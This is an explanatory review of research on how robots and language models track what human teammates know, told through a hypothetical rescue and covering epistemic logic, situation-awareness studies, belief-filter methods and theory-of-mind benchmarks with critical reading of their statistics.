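# How reliably language models reason about what teammates know in high-stakes human-robot teams

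## What does it mean for a robot to know what its teammates know?

A human-robot team is a group of people and robots that divide the roles in a shared task, such as searching a damaged building or repairing a machine. Its members seldom see the same things, so a robot has to estimate what each teammate has seen, heard, missed or forgotten. That affects what they do next and what the robot should tell each of them. Engineers have begun to give parts of this work to language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate new text.

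In a hypothetical rescue, a team of four is working at an earthquake-damaged building. Mara, a medic, is treating a casualty on the third floor. She came up by the east stair and plans to leave the same way. Idris, the team leader, is outside with a radio and a tablet. A ground robot is carrying supplies along Mara's corridor, and a drone is circling the building. The drone's camera shows that the east stair has collapsed, and the drone sends a warning to the whole team. The warning reaches Idris and the ground robot but not Mara, whose radio is behind two concrete walls. The ground robot's delivery log shows a receipt from Idris's tablet but none from Mara's radio. What should the robot conclude about what Mara knows, and about what Idris thinks she knows?

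### Knowledge, belief and their orders

Each team member sees only part of the situation, a condition called partial observability. An agent's belief state is what it takes to be true about the situation, rightly or wrongly. In Mara's belief state, the east stair is still standing. That was correct when she climbed it, but she didn't see anything that would tell her it had changed.

Knowledge is stricter than belief. Here p stands for "the east stair has collapsed" and K_a(p) for "agent a knows p". In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a paper on computers that exchange messages over a network, Halpern and Moses (1990) require that an agent can know only true things, so K_a(p) implies p. They define an agent as knowing p if p holds in every situation that would look the same to that agent. Mara does not know p, because everything she has seen and heard so far fits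 two worlds equally well. In one, the stair fell and the warning got lost. In the other, the stair stands and the drone sent nothing, so p is false. The robot can work out that K_Mara(p) does not hold without access to Mara's thoughts, provided it has a good record of what has reached her.

Mara does not know p, but that doesn't settle what she believes. She might be unsure about the stair and check before using it, or she might trust it and walk straight there. Because she climbed it earlier and has heard nothing since, the robot should assume she trusts it.

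A first-order belief is about the world, while a second-order belief is about another teammate's beliefs. The matching formula for second-order knowledge is K_a(K_b(p)), which means that a knows that b knows p. Idris saw that the warning went to the whole team, so he may well assume that Mara has read it. But K_Idris(K_Mara(p)) must be false, because Mara does not know p and nobody can know something that is false. Idris has a false second-order belief, which is arguably the most worrying thing in the example because it is why he does not pick up the radio.

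Researchers count the orders differently, sometimes within one paper, so the formula is a safer guide than the number. In *EnactToM*, a set of household tasks for teams of simulated agents, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) call K_a(K_b(p)) first-order reasoning in their text but list it as order 2 in their table. They stop at three nested K's, arguing that people also find deeper nesting difficult.

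### How a teammate comes to know something

Mara could learn about the stair by seeing it, by hearing about it from someone, or by inferring it, for example from a crash and a shudder in the floor. Formal definitions of knowledge differ in how they treat these routes. Juneja and colleagues count K_a(p) as satisfied once agent a has observed p or received it in a message, which leaves out inference and assumes that every delivered message is understood. Halpern and Moses define an agent as knowing whatever follows from its view, which means a tired medic knows everything she could have deduced. Halpern and Moses add that no single definition suits every application.

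Suppose Idris radios Mara that the east stair is out (p). Once his message arrives, K_Mara(p) holds, but Idris does not yet know that it arrived. Once he hears her reply, "copy, east stair is out," K_Idris(K_Mara(p)) holds, but Mara cannot be sure that he heard it. Halpern and Moses point out that each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. They prove that when delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot produce common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. Their standard example is two generals who must attack at the same moment or lose, and who can never exchange enough messengers to be certain that the other will attack.

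This is mostly not a problem for a rescue team. Mara needs only one level to avoid the stair, and Idris needs only two to stop worrying about her. But when a receipt is missing from its delivery log, the ground robot should consider that the warning may have arrived and the receipt been lost. Replies can also contain errors. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997), a study of American air traffic controllers, cites a review of cases in which controllers let aircraft come too close together. Errors in reading back an instruction were involved in 20% of those cases.

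### How the estimate goes wrong

Endsley and Rodgers list five ways in which people fail to take in information they need. They also report how often each appeared in an earlier review of 33 incidents involving air traffic controllers. The middle column below applies the list to Mara.

| What went wrong | What it would look like for Mara | Share of such failures among controllers |
|---|---|---|
| The information was not available | The warning never gets to her radio | 18.2% |
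| It was hard to detect | Dust hides the gap where the stair was | 6.1% |
| She did not look or listen | The alert sounds while she is stopping a bleed | 51.5% |
| She misperceived it | She hears "west stair" | 6.1% |
| She forgot it | She hears it, works for twenty minutes and heads east | 18.2% |

About half of the controllers' failures involved information that was available to them. Endsley and Rodgers warn against treating the incidents as representative, because they are few and were reported voluntarily. Still, they are a reason to distrust the simplest rule a robot could follow, that Mara knows whatever was in her field of view or came over her radio. She can also take in a message correctly but miss what it means for her, for instance if she does not realise that the "east stair" is the one she came up.

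The robot's own picture of the world also goes out of date, as Mara's does. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) gives an example from a cooking game that a person plays with a robot partner. The player put a plate down outside the robot's view, and the robot continued to represent it as in the player's hands. Because the robot based its estimate of the player's beliefs on its own, it wrongly estimated that the player also believed they were still holding the plate.

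### The false-belief test

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes, knows or wants, and to use that understanding. The classic test for it is the false-belief test, which researchers began giving to children in the 1980s. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The researcher then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could answer correctly by pointing to the marble, without considering what Sally believes.

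The ground robot could make the same mistake if someone asks it which way Mara will leave. Mara will head east, but the robot might answer "by the west stair" because that is the way it would go itself, given what it knows.

In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) built a false-belief test into a rescue exercise. Sixty-four teams of three searched a virtual building in the video game Minecraft. Each player's map showed the victims and rubble in a part of the building that the other two maps left blank. The players signalled to one another with numbered blocks. Two players had a key in which 1 meant "no victim here" and 2 meant an ordinary victim, while the third player's key swapped the two meanings. Software had to predict whether the third player would enter a room that a teammate had marked. A program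 will predict wrongly if it interprets the block using the teammate's key or relies on what is actually in the room.

Answering such a question correctly is literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is taking Mara's belief into account when acting, without being asked about it, and an agent can have one without the other.

### Situation awareness and shared mental models

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is in the scene, what it means for the task and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels. At Level 1, perception, Mara sees smoke at the west end of the corridor. At Level 2, comprehension, she realises that the smoke is between her and an exit. At Level 3, projection, she expects that in ten minutes she will not be able to get a casualty through the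 smoke. According to Endsley and Rodgers, 88% of the major airline accidents that investigators linked to pilot error involved a problem with situation awareness, and 72% of those problems arose at Level 1. If rescue resembles aviation in this respect, a robot that tracks only what Mara has perceived would still cover the most common kind of failure.

Endsley also devised the usual way to measure situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens, asks the person about the scene and compares the answers with the truth. Endsley and Rodgers had twenty air traffic controllers watch re-creations of real errors, stopping the playback two minutes before each error and again at the moment of the error. At each stop, the controllers had to mark the aircraft on a map of the airspace that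 showed none, give their altitude, speed and heading, and say which pairs would come too close if they held their course.

Kolb and Feigh used the same kind of pause for a different comparison. They interrupted their cooking game every 30 seconds to ask the player two questions, and scored the robot's model by how well it predicted the player's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. A robot that always predicts the true answer rightly scores badly wherever the player is mistaken. Nobody can pause a real rescue to question the medic, so the robot has to estimate what the medic knows from what it can observe.

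Teams also depend on shared mental models, meaning the overlap in members' understanding of the task, the situation and one another. In *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, Endsley and Jones (1997) say these models are valuable because two people with similar models reach the same conclusion from the same data, and so need to tell each other less. They cite a 1991 finding that better aircrews talked less than poorer ones, and they think shared models are the most likely reason. They also note an objection that if everyone on a team thinks alike, there is little point in having several people. They reply that the overlap need only cover the places where one person's actions affect another's work.

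A shared picture also has to be accurate. Endsley and Jones consider a team most at risk when its members share the same wrong picture, because they have no disagreement to alert them. Mara and Idris were in that position between the collapse and the drone's warning. Now that Idris is right and Mara is wrong, a single exchange about her route out would expose the difference.

### Two errors with different costs

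Endsley and Jones argue against telling everyone everything, because people would have to search through a lot of noise for the information they need. So the robot has to choose what to tell each teammate, and it can err by sharing too much or too little.

False attribution of knowledge means concluding that a teammate knows something they don't. If the robot wrongly concludes that Mara knows a stair is gone, it keeps delivering bandages without warning her, and she carries a casualty towards that stair. The reverse error is concluding that a teammate doesn't know something they do. The robot then tells Mara something she has already heard, which takes up a few seconds of her attention and some radio time.

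Redundant messages are not always harmless. In some of the tasks that Juneja and colleagues set, an agent may send only a limited number of messages, so a redundant one can take the place of one that matters. In a home, it may even be better to leave out a useful message than to send an unnecessary one. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that follows a person through a house where someone has moved most of the objects. The robot estimates which objects the person is wrong about, and a language model picks those worth mentioning for an activity such as cooking. With the prompt that Kolb and colleagues favour, 77% of the objects the model picked were relevant, but it picked only 41% of the relevant ones. Another prompt led it to pick 86% of the relevant objects, but also more irrelevant ones. Kolb and colleagues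 expect, though they did not test it, that people would rather have fewer suggestions than wrong ones. That seems right for someone looking for a frying pan, who can search the cupboards if the robot says nothing. Failing to mention collapsed stairs would be worse than giving an unnecessary warning, and how much worse depends on the hazard and on how many alerts Mara already has to deal with.

The robot can also make both errors about what one teammate knows of another's knowledge. If it wrongly concludes that Idris knows Mara is uninformed, it will leave the warning to him, while he assumes the drone has already warned her.

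### The jobs a language model may have

A model can serve as an observer that follows what the team says and does and reports who lacks which information. Freeman and colleagues tested six programs as observers before language models were commonly used for this. The programs worked from the game's data log and mostly did better than guessing, but human observers, who worked mainly from video and sound, beat all six on each of four measures. A language model would more likely read the radio transcript, and in Mara's case it would have to notice that she never acknowledges the warning, though Idris does.

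A model used as a planner decides what a robot does and says. In the tests by Juneja and colleagues, each model is itself an agent, with private information and limits on where it can go or whom it can message, and gets no instructions on how to coordinate. The ground robot's equivalent decision is whether to finish its delivery or turn round and find Mara.

A designer or another program can also ask a model to answer as Mara would. Kolb and Feigh gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a description of the kitchen and told it to reply as the player. A separate program had already reduced the description to what the robot believed the player had seen, which made the task easier. A model given the team's full record has to do that filtering itself. It must answer as someone who doesn't know about the drone's warning, even though the warning is in its input.

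## How can a robot estimate what a person has seen?

In Kolb and Feigh's cooking game, the robot estimates the player's beliefs by repeating two operations throughout the task. It works out which part of the scene an agent can see, then updates that agent's belief state with whatever is there. It runs both operations for itself and then for the player.

### The nested filter

Let O_t be the full scene at time t, meaning every object and its position, and let R be the region that an agent can see. The visibility filter, Φ, keeps only what lies inside that region:

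Φ(O_t, R) = O′_t

The belief update, B, combines what the agent can see now with what it believed a moment earlier:

B(O′_t, β_{t−1}) = β_t

In the first round, the robot filters the true scene through its own region, and the update gives the robot's belief state, β_robot. In the second round, it filters β_robot through the person's region, and the update gives β_pred, the belief state it predicts for the person. The second round starts from β_robot because the robot has no more accurate picture of the scene.

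In the game, a region is a 90° cone, a half-circle or a full circle, with a set radius. Every player had a half-circle of radius four in front of them. Suppose Mara's ground robot spots a gas cylinder at the end of her corridor. In the first round, the robot adds the cylinder to its own belief state. In the second, it checks whether the cylinder is inside Mara's field of view while she kneels facing the casualty. If the cylinder is outside her view, the robot leaves β_pred for Mara unchanged.

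This design can't represent Mara knowing about something the robot has missed. If she sees smoke through a window that the robot can't see out of, β_pred leaves the smoke out, and the robot may later tell her about something she already knows. The design also covers only what people see. The player and the robot in the cooking game could not communicate, so Kolb and Feigh did not have to represent what someone had heard. A robot in Mara's building would need another rule for radio messages.

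### Keeping track of things out of view

A camera image doesn't show that the tomato now on the left counter is the one that was on the right counter a minute ago. The update therefore needs object permanence, a way of treating things as the same things while they move in and out of view. Kolb and Feigh's program does this in three passes:

1. It matches objects that have stayed where they were to the objects it remembers there.
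2. It matches each remaining object to the nearest remembered object of the same kind. If something has gone because an agent picked it up, the program assumes it was the nearest one still unmatched.
3. It accounts for objects that have turned into something else. A new soup made of two tomatoes and an onion means that two tomatoes and an onion no longer exist.

The program can't detect when someone swaps two identical items, which is harmless with tomatoes but would matter with two oxygen cylinders if one were empty. The program also starts with a correct list of every ingredient in the kitchen, and nobody adds any during the game, whereas a rescue robot would have no such list.

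The misplaced plate from the previous section shows how an error passes through the filter. Once the plate is on a counter outside the robot's region, Φ returns no plate, so B leaves the old entry in β_robot. The second round then copies that entry into β_pred. A better model of the player's eyesight would not fix this, because the error was already in β_robot before the second filter ran.

### Rules, probabilities or a language model

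β_pred is stored as a scene graph, a list of objects with their properties and the relations between them, such as a plate being on a counter. To predict what the player would say or do, the robot needs some way of reasoning from that graph. Kolb and Feigh discuss three and tested two of them.

The traditional choice is a set of hand-written logical rules. To answer "How many more soups can be made/delivered?", a rule counts the ingredients and plates in β_pred and works out the maximum. An engineer can read the rules and trace a wrong answer to its source. But the rules work only for questions that someone prepared for, and they treat every entry as certain, so they can't represent that Mara probably trusts the stair.

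A robot can use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, to model what a person believes about a scene. The model lists the possible states of the whole scene and estimates how likely the person is to believe each is the real one. It also includes the probabilities of moving from one state to another, so the robot can predict how the situation may change. But the number of states can be very large. Ten objects that could each be in any of twenty places have about ten trillion possible arrangements. Kolb and Feigh describe this option but didn't test it, and they note that few researchers have applied it to real-world scenarios.

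A language model can read the scene graph as text and answer questions that nobody anticipated, but this takes much more computation. Kolb and Feigh used GPT-4 for this and gave it the current β_pred but no earlier states of the kitchen. The rules had already built β_pred, so GPT-4 never tracked anyone's beliefs, and its results are evidence only of how well it reasons from a finished estimate.

### How well the predictions matched the players

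Kolb and Feigh adapted Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot make soup together, so that each could see only part of it. They recruited 42 people online and kept 30, dropping anyone who got every question wrong or delivered no soup in at least one of the four kitchens. They paused each round, which lasted up to 90 seconds, to ask players multiple-choice questions about the scene, a method called SAGAT. A prediction of a player's answer scored one point if it matched, and half a point if it was a near miss on a question about location.

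The researchers recorded the games and replayed them afterwards, giving the robot 14 different fields of view. The robot's estimate of what the person had seen therefore didn't affect how it played, so the study can't show whether a better estimate would have made it a better partner.

The players' own answers were about 60 to 80% accurate, according to Kolb and Feigh's conference poster. The two methods, hand-written rules and GPT-4, predicted those answers with roughly 50 to 75% accuracy. They scored almost the same when the robot could see only a limited circle around itself. When it could see everything, GPT-4 scored higher, and the poster lists this among the main findings. But the p-value was 0.09, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. Researchers usually require less than one in twenty, so the study shows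 only that GPT-4 kept up with the hand-written rules.

Kolb and Feigh expected the rules to do much worse when the robot saw less of the kitchen. They found no significant decline and concluded that the method was resilient. That conclusion is too strong, because average scores differed between the three shapes of view, and with only 30 players a real drop could easily fail to reach significance. To show that low visibility does no harm, they needed to choose the largest drop they could accept and show that the data ruled out a larger one.

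The robot also had information that a rescue robot would lack. However small its field of view, it always knew the floor plan and the positions of the player, the pot and the serving station. Kolb and Feigh justify this by saying that real teammates would track one another by sound as well as sight. That may be reasonable in a kitchen, but in a damaged building, Mara's position is one of the first things the robot could lose, and the second filter cannot run without it.

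### What the filter misses

With full visibility, the robot's predictions matched the players' answers about as often as the true answers did, so the filter had found hardly any cases in which a player was wrong because they hadn't seen something. Kolb and Feigh attribute this to players soon seeing the changes that mattered but not always remembering them.

So a program that ignored the player and always gave the true answer would have scored about as well. The players were wrong about a fifth to two-fifths of the time, mostly about things that had been in front of them. The filter can't predict such mistakes because once an object falls inside R, B records it as known until the program has a reason to change the entry. It makes no allowance for a player who missed the onion while watching the pot, or who saw it and forgot.

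In Mara's case, this leads to the more dangerous of the two errors, which is assuming a person knows something they don't. The filter would also have counted many of the air traffic controllers mentioned earlier as informed, because the information they missed was available to them.

### From a flat kitchen to a house

Kolb and colleagues (2026) moved the nested filter into VirtualHome, a three-dimensional household simulator. They used the rearranged house from the previous section, which was tidy when the person left it. The person walks through the rooms for about a minute while the robot follows.

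The robot has a colour and depth camera, knows its own location and starts with a map of the tidy house. Image-recognition software finds objects and people in each frame. To estimate where a person is looking, the program uses the direction their hips and shoulders face, because head direction is unreliable from across a room. It then finds the objects in the robot's belief state that are within the person's field of view and not behind a wall, and adds them to the person's predicted belief state.

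The robot often loses sight of the person. When it finds them again, it uses A*, a standard route-finding method, to work out a path they could have taken, and assumes they saw what was visible along it. If Mara avoided the obvious route, the robot would assume she had seen things she never passed. The program also looks up objects at their current estimated locations rather than where they were when the person walked by. If Mara passed the east stair before it fell, a robot that has since learned of the collapse could reconstruct her walk and wrongly conclude that she saw the damage. Kolb and colleagues list the use of past object locations as future work.

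### Measuring the gap between two belief states

To score the estimate, Kolb and colleagues measure how far apart two belief states place the same objects. They call the measure Summed Minimum Cost by Class, or SMCC:

SMCC(A, B) = Σ_c minCost(A_c, B_c)

Here c is a class of object, such as torches, and minCost is the smallest total distance over all ways of pairing the objects of that class in A with those in B. Objects in one class are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which torch someone thinks is where. Kolb and colleagues divide the total by the number of objects to get an average error in metres.

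Suppose the robot predicts that Mara believes there are torches at 0 m and 6 m along a corridor and a stretcher at 10 m. She actually believes the torches are at 1 m and 7 m and the stretcher is at 14 m.

- Pairing 0 with 1 and 6 with 7 costs 1 + 1 = 2 m. The other pairing, 0 with 7 and 6 with 1, costs 7 + 5 = 12 m, so the torches contribute 2 m.
- The stretcher contributes 4 m.
- SMCC is 2 + 4 = 6 m, or 2 m per object.

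The average would also be 2 m if the robot located the torches exactly but was 6 m off on the stretcher, which might be the only thing Mara needs. SMCC measures only position, so it would miss the mistake in our rescue. The stair is in the same place in both belief states, which differ in whether anyone can walk down it.

### Results in the simulated house and on a real robot

The robot's estimate of where the simulated person believed objects to be was off by about 0.36 m per object. The person's beliefs were substantially further from the true layout, so the robot could usefully tell which objects the person was wrong about. More than a third of the robot's error came from the simulator, which doesn't give the exact direction of an agent's camera.

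Kolb and colleagues then replaced parts of the robot's perception with perfect information from the simulator. The error stayed between 0.34 and 0.38 m in every combination, which they take as a sign that the perception software was accurate. Removing the path reconstruction did not make the estimate worse either; the error was 0.345 m. The robot was following the person closely, so there were probably few gaps in the path to fill, and the scenario is weak evidence of how well the method would work if Mara were out of sight for ten minutes.

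This evaluation used a simulated person rather than human participants. The simulated person recognised objects perfectly and updated its beliefs in the way the robot assumed, so the 0.36 m figure leaves out the errors of attention and memory that limited the earlier study. Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no record of what someone has seen with a degree of confidence that could depend on how long an object was in view and how close it was to the centre of the person's gaze. They also ran the system on a Stretch RE2, a wheeled household robot, with the core code unchanged. It could map objects, find a person and infer their beliefs, but they report substantial hardware limitations and give no error figure.

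The language model, Qwen2.5-32B, was used only in the last step, to choose what to tell the person. It chose from a list of every object that the robot believed was too far from where the person thought an object of that kind was. It did not estimate what the person believed, and it couldn't mention an object that the earlier steps had missed. Kolb and colleagues found that a much smaller text classifier did comparably well at choosing objects. It picked 72% of the relevant objects, though fewer than half of its picks were relevant.

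### Models that watch for themselves

A multimodal model, which takes images or sound as well as text, could in principle replace the whole chain. *Investigating Theory of Mind Capabilities in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Van Groenestijn, Raman and Kober, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this. Thirteen people moved objects around a simulated house while saying their thoughts aloud, and a robot dog moved things at random. In half of the rounds, people returned to find objects away from where they had left them. Removing faulty recordings left 94.

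Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo, then had to list each belief update. An update consists of an object, a place, whether the person now thinks the object is or isn't there, and the time. The models worked from a transcript of the person's narration, from frames of first-person video, or from both.

Nobody could check these lists against the person's actual beliefs, so van Groenestijn and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.67 as poor. Two updates counted as matching if they were within 15 seconds of each other. The researchers also checked whether each list included the two objects the person had to move and where they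 ended up, since nearly all participants had identified these correctly.

| Input | Average agreement between models (alpha) | GPT-4o named both objects | GPT-4o gave both final places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narration only | 0.52 | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| Video only | 0.03 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Narration and video | 0.50 | 77.4% | 54.8% |

Adding video to the narration made almost no difference, and with video alone the models mostly found nothing or invented objects. The better scores depend heavily on the narration, since a person who says "I left the sugar in the bedroom" has already stated the belief. Even with narration, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo tended to mistake a wish for a belief. Four people also marked updates from some of the videos, and their agreement with the models was only slightly above chance. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how well the four agreed with one another.

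These are 2024 models, and a failure on video could come from recognising objects, reading the person's movements or keeping track over time. Later studies test the visibility step more directly. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI models a room from above, with a person and a symbol on the floor. The models struggled in pilot tests to tell which way the person was facing, so the researchers drew an arrow to show it. With the arrow, o4-mini's judgements of whether the person could see the symbol were correct 81 to 99% of the time, depending on the angle, and GPT-4o's were correct 67 to 78% of the time.

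Judging how things look from the person's position was harder. o3 identified which symbol was on the person's left or right with 77% accuracy when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, but only 31% when they faced the opposite way. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that 24 models recognised 90.4% of the time that another agent sees things differently, but worked out what it sees only 10.3% of the time. A robot that made this mistake could correctly determine that Mara can see two doors and still send her through the wrong one by saying "left".

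An explicit visibility check may help. Zhou and Kong (2026), in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, gave models video from one person's viewpoint and asked where a second person would think the first was. Gemini alone answered 34% of these questions correctly. In Zhou and Kong's system, Gemini instead extracts positions and directions, the system checks whether the first person is in the second's field of view, and another model, DeepSeek, reasons from the result. Accuracy rose to 51%, though some of the gain may come from using a second model. The check also depends on knowing which way the second person faces, which Gemini got right only about 60% of the time. Each answer took a minute, nearly all of it spent on the video, which is a long time if Mara is already walking towards the stair.

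The newest models do better on simple scenes. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested models up to the GPT-6 family on pictures of three or four numbered blocks, with a partition hiding the largest from a "director" across the table. When asked which blocks the director could see, the models mostly answered correctly. But six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often when they had to answer that question before responding to the director's instruction to "move the largest block". GPT-6 Astra was an exception, choosing the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even with the question.

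Guo and colleagues also tried putting the list of visible blocks in the prompt instead of asking the model for it. All four models they tested this way chose the hidden block less often when given the list than when asked for it, by 28 to 87 points. This somewhat supports Kolb and Feigh's arrangement, in which a separate program works out what the person can see and gives the language model the result.

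## Can language models follow who knows what as a team talks and works?

A filter over fields of view doesn't give a robot any record of what people have told one another. In Mara's rescue, that information is in the radio traffic. A language model could follow the traffic as an observer reading the transcript, or as a participant with a partial view and its own job.

### Reading along with a search team

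In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025; final version published at the dialogue research conference SIGDIAL in 2026) tested models as observers of real conversations. The recordings come from the Cooperative Remote Search Task, in which a searcher walks through one floor of a building while a director elsewhere guides them by voice from a map. The pair must find boxes, mark them on the map and move the blocks inside some of them. The map is incomplete and shows some boxes in the wrong places. Idris and Mara are in much the same position, since he has the overview and she sees what is there.

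The full collection covers 23 pairs. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used the six conversations that came with video from the searcher's head camera, which contain 1,142 utterances. For every utterance, an annotator records any change in nine fields: what each person believes, what each thinks the other believes, what each has committed to, what each is trying to achieve, and what they both believe. These records form a running trace of the pair's shared mental model. In an example from the instructions, the director asks whether there is a filing cabinet straight ahead and the searcher says "yes". The annotator should then record that the searcher believes there is a cabinet, and that the director believes the searcher believes it.

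Three models wrote traces from the transcript alone: OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 8.5B, a small model from Google. Two people did the same without the video. Two people with the video, which also showed the searcher's position on the director's map, wrote the trace that served as the standard. A language model then compared every other trace with the standard and sorted the mismatches into four types:

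- In a contradiction, the trace conflicts directly with the standard, for example by placing the searcher in room 2 instead of room 3.
- In a false belief, the trace gets a fact wrong in some other way, such as recording a green box where the director believes there is a pink one.
- An unsupported belief is an addition that the standard neither confirms nor rules out.
- An omission is a change that appears in the standard but not in the trace.

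| Who wrote the trace | Contradictions | False beliefs | Unsupported beliefs | Omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 18 | 645 | 394 | 1,238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 25 | 1,510 | 930 | 3,396 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 5 | 446 | 1 | 1,265 |
| Two people without video | 958 | 3 | 233 | 383 | 1,577 |

The figures are sums of the published counts for the six conversations. At face value, the people did better than Claude but worse than o3-mini and Gemma. The people added far fewer unsupported beliefs than any model but contradicted the standard slightly more often than even Claude. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that models write coherent traces but don't reliably ground them in the surroundings, and that spatial language and hesitations such as "uh" cause mistakes.

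### How far to trust the judge

Each model judged its own trace, and Claude judged the one the two people wrote. For the first conversation, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' findings by hand.

| Trace | Judge | Mismatches reported | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people without video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 (52%) |
| Gemma 8.5B | Gemma 8.5B | 186 | 147 (79%) |
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 (88%) |
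| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 (73%) |

Before the hand check, the people looked no better than Gemma or o3-mini. With the false alarms removed, they had about a third fewer errors than either model. Only this one conversation was checked by hand, but the result reverses the ranking in the raw totals.

Checking the mismatches a judge reported doesn't show which ones it missed. Gemma reported a single omission in 1,142 utterances, while the other judges reported hundreds. Because Gemma was judging its own traces, we can't tell from the counts whether the traces left almost nothing out or Gemma is bad at noticing omissions. In their preprint, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that using different judges makes the comparison uneven, and they recommend one separate judge for all traces.

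The categories are also not entirely clear, because contradiction is defined in two ways. The main text defines it as the searcher and the director holding opposite beliefs at the same moment, so a correct trace should contain contradictions whenever the faulty map misleads the director. The judge's instructions define it as one annotator asserting what the other denies, and the counts appear to follow this second definition. Under it, contradictions and false beliefs overlap almost completely, which may be why the judges found so few false beliefs.

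Kowalyshyn and Scheutz turn the counts into a score between 0 and 1. For a trace with r mismatches in a conversation of N utterances, the rate is s = r/N and the score is

S = 1 − (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest rates in the study. o3-mini gets a perfect 1.000 for the second conversation, with 120 mismatches in 147 utterances. Claude gets 0.000 for the third, with 745 in 225. A score of 1 therefore means the best result in this study, which was still about four mismatches for every five utterances.

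Little evidence supports the claim about spatial language and hesitations. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz give three examples, two of them errors. In one, the searcher says "yes" and Gemma records a belief about what the searcher knows about a platform and some cubicles. That belief isn't in the standard, but the filing-cabinet example had shown the models how to make a similar inference. In the other, o3-mini attributes an unsupported goal to the director after a sentence containing "uh". The third example is a hesitation that Claude handled correctly. In the preprint, they also suggest that models accumulate unsupported beliefs as a conversation goes on, since the rates are highest in the two longest conversations. But their own figures show that o3-mini and Claude had their highest rates in the second-shortest conversation.

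Some mismatches were unavoidable because a transcript can't show, for example, that a searcher walked into room 3 without saying so. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz distinguish such gaps from reasoning errors, but their counts combine the two. No model received the video, so the study can't show how many of the mismatches better information would have prevented. Kolb and Feigh asked their players what they believed at the time, but nobody asked the searchers or directors in this study, so the models were judged against an outsider's interpretation of those beliefs.

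For a rescue team, the type of error matters more than the total. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz rank omissions as the least severe type, though they weight all four equally in the score. Leaving out Idris's belief that Mara has had the warning would be an omission, and it would hide why he isn't calling her. Adding without evidence that Mara knows about the stair would be false attribution of knowledge. Unsupported additions were the most common error for both o3-mini and Claude. A trace with one entry per utterance has no entry for silence, so it would not show that Mara never acknowledged the warning.

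### Three models, five rooms and five bombs

A participant has less information than an observer with the full transcript, and its mistakes can mislead the rest of the team. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, ran an early test of models as participants in a text game modelled on search and rescue. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the test shows clearly how a team can succeed while its members are wrong about one another.

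Three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, look for five bombs in five connected rooms. To defuse a bomb, they must cut its coloured wires in the right order. There are three colours, and each agent carries cutters for only two of them, so some bombs need more than one agent. Each correct cut earns the team 10 points, up to 90. In each round, an agent can move to an adjacent room, inspect a bomb or use a cutter, and it can also send a message, which goes to both teammates. Each agent can see what is in its own room and where its teammates are, but it learns what they did or found only from messages.

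The same model played all three agents, either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT. These models could take in only a limited amount of text, so each agent kept only the rules and the last two rounds. Li and colleagues therefore tried giving GPT-4 a written belief state, a short text that the agent updated after every observation. It listed the agent's teammates' locations, the connections between rooms, the location and wire sequence of each bomb, and who carried which cutters. If Alpha inspected bomb 1 and found that its wire sequence was red, Alpha changed "unknown" to "red", and the entry remained after the inspection had dropped out of Alpha's memory. The text recorded what the agent itself knew and had no entry for what a teammate such as Charlie knew.

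After each action, Li and colleagues also asked the agent a question about its result. The questions came at three levels:

- whether the agent itself knows, for example, what is in Room 5
- whether a teammate knows it
- whether a teammate is aware that the agent knows it

In the notation used for Mara, with p for the contents of Room 5, Alpha is asked about K_Charlie(p) at the second level and K_Charlie(K_Alpha(p)) at the third.

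| Team | Points | Rounds needed | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | Teammate's awareness of the agent's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 30.0 (the limit) | 79.0% | 41.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 with written belief state | 90 | 12.3 | 97.2% | 80.1% | 69.4% |

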